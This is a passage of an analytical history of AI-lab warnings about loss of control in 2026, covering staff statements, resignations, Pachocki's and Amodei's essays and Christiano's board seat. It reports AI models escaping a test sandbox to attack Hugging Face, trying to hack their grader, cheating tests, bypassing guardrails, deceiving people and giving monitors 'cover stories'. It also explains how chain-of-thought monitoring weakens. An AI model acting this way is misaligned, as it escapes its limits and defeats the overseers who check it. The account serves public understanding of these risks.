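The moderator of that day's discussion said that OpenAI had brought in many researchers very early to work with the policy staff. One speaker, evidently Altman, recalled "reading the blueprint after the researchers wrote it", according to the muddled transcript of OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). Ecoffet, one of those researchers, was among the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper in 2023 and had never worked on a policy document before the blueprint. So a colleague of Leike and Sutskever who stayed at OpenAI helped to write a text that names the danger they had warned about. This doesn't show who wrote that particular sentence, but it suggests that the staff who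 remained could still get the subject into a company paper after the Superalignment team was closed.

Altman, speaking without a text, emphasized society's resilience instead. He said "classical AI safety thinking" had assumed that there would be very few AIs, so everything depended on making those few do the right thing. He now expected many AIs from many developers, including open models that anyone can run, and thought this picture "actually more stable, but more complex". If one company stops its model from attacking computer systems, he argued, someone will use another company's. He said society therefore needs AI that finds and repairs weak software, systems that detect new diseases, and quick treatments. He insisted that "this doesn't get us off the hook in any way of aligning our systems", but both of his main examples were of people misusing AI that obeys them.

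This is the best explanation Altman gave in these months for talking less about misalignment. He based it on how AI has developed and did not refer to the people who had left. The argument is incomplete because a million copies of one model share whatever flaws its training gave them, and developers who use similar methods may produce similar flaws, so many AIs can still fail together. Leike or Sutskever might have raised this with him, though it is unclear whether he would have listened. The moderator had also asked him about resilience, which invited the answer he gave.

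He sounded uneasy, comparing the moment to a night in early 2020 when he walked through San Francisco in a mask, past crowded bars, sure that a lockdown was coming. The April panel also mentioned OpenAI's official goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, after which AI progress might speed up further, and described the danger as disruption. In 2023, the Superalignment team had wanted to build an automated *alignment* researcher.

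On the witness stand in May, Altman said OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions, according to Fortune (2026). He was explaining why he had resisted Musk's attempts to gain more power over the company. His worry was that one person might have too much control over AI, which is nearly the opposite of losing control of it, but a search of his statements for "control" would pick this up as a warning about loss of control.

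In June, OpenAI partly filled the gap left by Brundage's team. It hired Dean Ball, a co-author of the White House's AI Action Plan, to lead a small Strategic Futures team from 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team would report to Jason Kwon and work on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and jobs, covering both proposals for new laws and OpenAI's internal rules. He came from AI policy rather than alignment research, and arrived three months after the April paper.

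## July to early September 2026: employees who stayed speak in public

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Over the next seven weeks, hundreds of people at AI companies signed warnings about losing control of AI, and very few of them were resigning. In 2024, most of the best-known warnings came from people who had already left their companies.

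### The summer's incidents

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that a handful of OpenAI's models had worked together to escape a closed test environment and attack Hugging Face, and that their developers had not detected it. Altman called the break-in "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

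The disclosure led Anthropic to search its test records. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing a standard hacking exercise, but the test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its search of roughly 141,000 records had missed and which had gone undetected since January.

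Human error explains part of this, since someone should have checked the internet connection. A model on a hacking exercise may also not detect that it has left the practice area. But nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders, and the companies were slow to notice the attacks. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

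### What the employees asked for

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

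The statement had 1,134 signatures when it was published on 28 July and 1,171 within days, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By 9 September it had more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Most of the signers had therefore signed before it was published.

The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to pause or slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so in July 2026. They did not say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used that option, or who would decide, and they asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like AI companies to start designing mechanisms for a pause or slowdown before the government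 got involved.

The request was modest enough for senior people to support easily. They could sign it whether they wanted to halt AI research the next day or thought a halt would never be needed. The signers included Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Dario Amodei; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI group. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the request.

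Some signers personally held much stronger views than the statement expressed. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the intent behind the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors, wrote in a comment of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single participant was willing to leave.

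The names also show that both those who resigned in 2024 and those who stayed included people who were worried. Leike and Schulman, who had left OpenAI, signed the same text as Pachocki, who had stayed. *Governance of superintelligence*, which had suggested a form of pacing in 2023, thanked both Wojciech Zaremba, who now worked for OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and Schulman.

It is less clear what prompted the statement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described it as a response to the escape of OpenAI's models. But the signers mentioned no incident and argued entirely from the automation of AI research. The organisers may well have started before 21 July, because otherwise they would have had to collect more than a thousand signatures at competing companies within a week.

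The statement also isn't a good test of whether staff can influence their leaders. Amodei may have signed because his employees persuaded him, or some of them may have signed because he did. His signature and the two companies' endorsements don't show which happened.

### A warning from Sutskever's successor

Pachocki went much further under his own name on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on its website. He was known for making models more capable, but much of *An Alien Mind* is about alignment and monitoring AI systems.

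Pachocki began with a night in mid-2023, when early results convinced him that OpenAI could build models that reason at length. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes, and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". Sutskever and Leike announced the Superalignment team around the same time. If Pachocki remembers correctly, he was already worried when he replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, so a failure on his part to see the danger cannot explain why the company said less about it in the years that followed. But he was writing three years later, and people tend to remember their early views as more correct than they were.

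Pachocki called alignment the core problem in AI research and divided it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to do what it is asked to do. Value alignment is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, when a situation is new, and when it thinks nobody is watching. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long term. Value alignment is hard because a more capable system faces more situations that its training did not cover.

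He described two main ways of training for alignment, each with a weakness:

- Developers can reward a model for following written principles, usually with another AI system as the judge. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. In the Hugging Face attack, the models kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.
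- Developers can build on what a model has learned from text, for example by giving it writing that encourages good behaviour. If they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki said that checking a model's behaviour is arguably even more important than the training methods, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. To check behaviour, OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. The company rewards the result and tries not to judge the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. If trainers punish a model for writing "I will delete the failing test" before deleting it, the model may learn to delete the test without writing the sentence.

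According to Pachocki, this check is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hoped that OpenAI could repair the method or combine it with monitors that read a model's internal workings, but he expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

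In July 2023, Leike and Sutskever had raised a similar worry in a footnote, about what future models might do. Pachocki was reporting OpenAI's own evaluations, days after the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. He considered Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, so his warning was partly that OpenAI was becoming less able to check such judgements.

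He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards, and he wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

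### His case for continuing

Pachocki thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was defence. He said AI systems were becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and people would need capable, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue systems. He added that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also thought that working towards recursive self-improvement was the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier of research, but he stressed that speeding up was not necessarily the right choice for researchers as a whole.

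Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called part of this argument circular, because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI was to build more of it. The argument makes sense if OpenAI's competitors will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. It weakens once they agree to slow down, because OpenAI then has less to defend against. Pachocki's two positions are therefore easiest to reconcile if everyone slows down together, which is presumably why he ended by asking governments to make international coordination a top priority.

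OpenAI's conduct was harder to reconcile with the essay. On the same day, the company published an unsigned post about how AI was speeding up its research. By mid-August, Kahn reported, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every day of human work. OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Two days later, according to Nolan, it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. So when Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back as needed, it had already been training that model for nine days. Its leaders may have thought they did not need to hold back yet.

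Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a review also titled *An Alien Mind*, wrote that he would be much more confident in OpenAI if more of its communications were like Pachocki's. He objected that the company was still working towards recursive self-improvement when it could have aimed at mathematics or medicine. He also thought that Pachocki had hurried to prevent misunderstandings after a leak about changes to the design of OpenAI's models. If so, the leak may explain why the essay appeared that week, but it does little to explain Pachocki's views.

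The essay by Sutskever's successor gives a warning at least as detailed as the one from July 2023, which counts against the view that OpenAI went quiet because Sutskever left. But it came nearly 28 months after the successor's promotion. If he was worried the whole time, something else held him back or moved him to write. New evidence is the most plausible explanation, because he cited internal results on the speed of progress, the summer's incidents and the weakening of OpenAI's main check.

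### A pretraining researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). By his own account he worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher. Pretraining research mainly makes models more capable, so his resignation should not be counted as the departure of a safety researcher.

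In a series of seven posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave a different reason for each:

- At OpenAI, many people had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".
- At Anthropic, people understood the stakes well but were locked in a race, because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first.

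The charge against OpenAI fits the departure explanation fairly well, since the company had lost many of its most worried employees and hired hundreds of people for other work. The charge against Anthropic fits the common-cause explanation, because competition drives employees there who are already worried. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so he had probably joined OpenAI around autumn 2023 and seen the company before and after the main departures. He did not say whether OpenAI's staff used to take the stakes more seriously.

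Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, leaders who said little in public already knew of the danger without reminders from staff, and would not have forgotten it when someone resigned. But he named nobody, and as a pretraining researcher he had probably heard more from senior researchers than from chief executives.

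He was less critical of Anthropic in an interview with Axios, saying he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that competitive pressure would eventually lead people to cut corners in overseeing their models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

He had some hope that companies would coordinate, because he thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more realistic. But he thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Although he had just given up his own chance to protest from inside, he ended by encouraging others to do so, asking researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

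### Why so many people read it

Axios reported that the posts had over 115 million views by the next day, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million on 10 September. Lichtenberg found that Leike's resignation thread in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and that Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's posts had about 25 times as many views as Leike's thread, although Coxon had much less standing than Leike, who had run a team and could describe the computing power it had lost.

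Lichtenberg argued that the audience had changed more than the message. In May 2024, data centres were barely a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build them quickly, and many people blamed AI for higher electricity bills. Coxon told ABC News that the moment was ripe. Lichtenberg also suggested that there might be an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not make Coxon more credible than Leike.

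Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reported. Cruz had chaired the friendly hearing at which Altman testified in May 2025. An executive who tailors statements to the audience would have had a reason to talk about danger again, even if the company had rehired no safety researchers.

### Hubinger and Marks agree, and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

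In a longer answer, written in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI companies continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible competitors would otherwise win. Researchers have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but none that can reliably align them. Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make each generation of AI systems good enough at alignment training to align the next one better than people can align today's. This is close to the plan the Superalignment team announced in 2023, and the same objection applies.

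Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This supports Coxon's claim about private fear, but the opposite would have to be true for the departure explanation to work, because in that explanation leaders rely on worried staff below them. Marks works at Anthropic, however, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the pattern may be weaker at other companies.

Hubinger sounded gloomier than his colleague Leike, who had written in January that alignment increasingly looked solvable. Researchers had given similar numbers before. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. But it was unusual for the person in charge of the work to say publicly, while still employed, that his company lacked a plan.

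Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. The objection is that someone who believes AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone should not go to work helping to build it. Marks answered that he does safety research in the hope of making that outcome less likely. His answer is reasonable if his work reduces the danger more than his presence adds to it by helping Anthropic compete. Nobody can measure either effect well, and people who hold shares in the company have a financial reason to judge his answer generously.

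### Christiano returns to OpenAI

On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research until he left in 2021. He would also serve on the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explained that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave two main reasons:

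1. AI systems may soon be able to do all of the research that improves AI. OpenAI had predicted that this might happen within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better AI researchers would then produce still better ones. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power, in which case six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so.
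2. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He wrote that the recent incidents suggested this was more than a theoretical possibility.

He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and thought most people could then die. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so he expected the yearly risk to grow. He presented the figures as a rough guide to his beliefs, and they are not directly comparable with other people's.

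| Who | Estimate | What the estimate covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical respondent, 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | None given |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly", including through misuse | None given |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano | 4%, then 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year, then three |

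Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence and working towards common standards. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

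How much he can do depends on the committee's powers. It can delay the launch of a model, and Christiano described its role as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk. But the danger he described could arise before any launch, while AI systems inside the company are improving their successors, so the power to delay launches would not be enough to stop it. It is less clear whether the committee can halt training or the internal use of a model. It has no known role in approving Altman's public statements, although a director can always ask to see a draft.

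Christiano's appointment gave someone worried about misalignment a formal position at OpenAI again, nearly three years after Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. Pachocki's essay came out three days before Christiano's announcement, and Christiano cited it as something he agreed with. The departure explanation would look stronger if OpenAI's leaders had begun to warn about losing control only after the appointment. Christiano may have talked to them while they were recruiting him, but the essay strongly suggests that Pachocki reached his views through his own work.

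### Did voice replace exit?

Many more employees chose what Albert Hirschman called "voice", speaking up rather than leaving, in the summer of 2026 than two years earlier. Of the 13 people who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024, five still worked at a leading AI company, and only one of them, Neel Nanda, gave his name. The July 2026 statement came out with the names of 867 employees who had signed it.

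The comparison overstates how much easier it had become to speak up by 2026. The 2024 signers made demands of AI companies, whereas the 2026 signers made their request to the US government, with the approval of two of their employers. That was much safer, yet nearly a quarter of them still wanted to be anonymous. Hubinger's reply is better evidence that speaking up had become easier, because he criticised the state of his own company's work under his own name.

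Coxon resigned six weeks after the statement appeared, so speaking out had not simply replaced resigning. His resignation then prompted Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who were staying in their jobs, to raise concerns that were not in the statement, such as the chance of extinction and the lack of a plan.

It is also unclear how much the protests had achieved by early September. Nolan attributed the companies' pauses in training partly to their researchers' growing concern, but the incidents alone gave the companies enough reason to pause. OpenAI nevertheless started training its next model on 28 August.

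Staff may also have stayed for the money. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own sale. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that this left him nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI. Colleagues with years of shares had far more to lose by resigning. Once those shares trade publicly and staff can sell them, they will give up much less money by leaving, and some of the people who spoke up from inside that summer may then resign.

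## September to December 2026: chief executives warn of losing control again

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. By the end of November, Altman had warned several times about losing control of AI, OpenAI had shelved a model, and Anthropic had put off training one.

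### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He thought this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

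The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Amodei said the AI agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if its own models had carried out the attack.

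Neither reason is a resignation. Amodei then proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
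3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The only step Anthropic took immediately would let outsiders observe its work, which does not in itself slow anything down.

Amodei also said that a pause had "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

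This explains how Amodei could sign the statement on extinction in May 2023 without wanting a pause. But it understates what researchers could do at the time. The Superalignment team learned something useful from its experiments on GPT-4, although it could not study serious deception in models too weak to attempt it. Amodei says his view of the danger had changed less than his view of what more time could achieve.

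### Altman's warning

Altman replied on X that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, which he called "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Musk, who had given similar warnings for years, wrote only "Dario is right".

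In a more detailed second post, Altman wrote that AI progress could "go very badly" in two ways (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In one, people lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable", adding that "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity". In the other, one person, company or country uses AI to gain enormous power. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between the two, with alignment techniques that stay ahead of what models can do. Like Amodei, he said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

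Altman had raised the same two subjects in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, but there he listed them as things to do, and in 2026 he presented them as disasters. He was still doing so in November, when he told a podcast that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems "and we can't get it back", as TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reported. He seems to have had this concern since at least 2025, and he became much more willing to spell it out.

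Altman also came to take the Hugging Face attack more seriously. In July he had called it "a significant security incident". In mid-September he described it as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He told the magazine that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it was aligned with their intentions. OpenAI was already training its next model, and outsiders could not yet check whether it had made such a case.

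In early October, Altman said that people who want AI have to accept that "some bad things" will happen, according to *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026). Accepting smaller harms is consistent with ruling out a loss of control, but a reader who saw only that headline would not have guessed what he had posted three weeks earlier.

### Why September?

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of event |
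|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their statement on pacing, which Amodei also signs | Staff pressure |
| 3 September | Axios publishes an interview with Altman as a "sobering siren" | Executive's warning |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki publishes "An Alien Mind" | Research leader's warning |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Resignation |
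| 9 September | Paul Christiano announces that he is joining the OpenAI Foundation's board | Appointment |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Altman and Musk agree | Executives' warnings |
| 14 September | Axios reports Altman's post on the two dangers | Executive's warning |

Coxon's resignation is the obvious candidate for what prompted these warnings, although Altman's had already begun. The resignation came shortly before the essay, and on 13 September Amodei told CNN that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. But five days before Coxon resigned, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) reported that some of the most powerful people in AI were warning of even more ominous behaviour by AI systems in the coming weeks or months.

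Amodei had probably begun his essay before Coxon resigned, too. He linked to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR had published on 26 August, and he committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, a decision few companies could make in four days. He also linked to Pachocki's essay of 6 September, so he was still working on the text that week. Coxon may have influenced the essay's date or tone, but he is less likely to have supplied its argument.

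The case that staff pressure influenced what the chief executives said is stronger if it includes people who stayed. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement and linked to it. At OpenAI, Altman said the subject had occupied internal discussions for weeks, and his chief scientist had just written about it at length. Employees had also gathered much of the evidence that the two chief executives cited.

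Amodei believes that employees can influence executives, at least at other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might cite a practice they don't care about. Still, people can influence a company's leaders by refusing to work for them, which Albert Hirschman's account of exit and voice does not obviously cover.

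One reason to think the executives were reacting to the same evidence is that Altman, Amodei and Musk have very different staffs. Anthropic had many alignment researchers, OpenAI had lost a large share of its own, and xAI reportedly had few. If pressure from alignment researchers were the main cause, the three would not be expected to agree on the same day. But all three could read about the Hugging Face attack, and Altman and Amodei could also see unusual research results inside their companies. One of OpenAI's unreleased systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and Altman told Fortune that he had not expected this so soon.

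Executives' explanations deserve some suspicion, since saying that evidence changed your mind is more dignified than saying your employees did. The two explanations also overlap, because the evidence came partly from employees and from METR's evaluators. But the timing suggests that executives and employees were reacting to the same events. Misbehaviour in tests had not been enough on its own. Amodei listed deception and blackmail by Claude in January, yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. The new developments by September were an attack on a real company and faster progress.

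Public attention made it easier for chief executives to speak. After Coxon's posts spread, a chief executive who gave a warning that might have sounded eccentric in 2025 was agreeing with senators and much of the public. That could explain why Altman repeated himself so often, but not the interview of 3 September, which came before the posts.

Planned stock offerings could have encouraged or discouraged these warnings. A company selling shares has to tell buyers about serious risks, and calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful, but warnings might also scare investors away. Anthropic's investors seem to have preferred less frightening messages. At a closed meeting earlier in 2026, a director proposed an image campaign about benefits such as drug discovery, and Amodei refused on the spot, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The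 Information. He said that this time the question was closer to human survival. Anthropic then ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

The timing of the share offerings also makes them a weak explanation for why Amodei and Altman spoke up together. Anthropic was close to its offering in September, while Altman had ruled one out for OpenAI in 2026, yet both men gave much the same warning. Amodei wrote his second essay after Anthropic's shares had begun trading. The offerings may still have affected the wording of the warnings.

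### Evaluators, a shelved model and a leaked bill

Both companies kept their promise about evaluators within about two months. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements give outsiders a freedom to publish that Miles Brundage had missed as an employee.

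In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Evaluators can make it riskier for a chief executive to exaggerate how safe a model is, but they have no power to stop its training.

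OpenAI took a more expensive step in late September by shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Reuters also cited reports that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI would have had little reason to give up a finished product if it only wanted to sound careful. The sacrifice was fairly short, though, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

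Anthropic's lobbying was harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. In October, someone leaked a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than the main existing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. Anthropic may have intended this from the start and drafted the bill badly, or critics may have changed its position. Those critics were mostly outside safety advocates, so any pressure that changed Anthropic's position probably did not come from its own researchers.

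### Employees who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported a deeper disagreement inside OpenAI and Anthropic. More than two dozen sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control.

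The sources described two technical problems:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests. As models become more capable, they also get better at cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails when that leads to a higher score.
- The most advanced models sometimes hide their written reasoning altogether or produce a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Pachocki had described a milder form of the second problem in September. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

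Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep future models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would protect the public from misuse, but not from the danger Christiano had described, which could arise before any release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

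Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees hold these views, especially since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the account is relevant to whether staff had influenced their leaders. Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that they would choose profits over safety. If staff had persuaded Altman and Amodei to issue their warnings, it is a little odd that they felt so unheard two months later. They may have wanted action more than public warnings, or the newest models may have alarmed them further.

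Mills described a debate mostly among people still close to the work, not a new wave of resignations. That continued the pattern of the summer, when far more employees spoke up than left. Anonymous complaints put less pressure on a chief executive than Coxon's posts did, because the complainant can't be interviewed on television.

### The announcements of 30 November

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted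 the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to Axios for the article of 24 November, so it had made the decision before the employees' doubts became public.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

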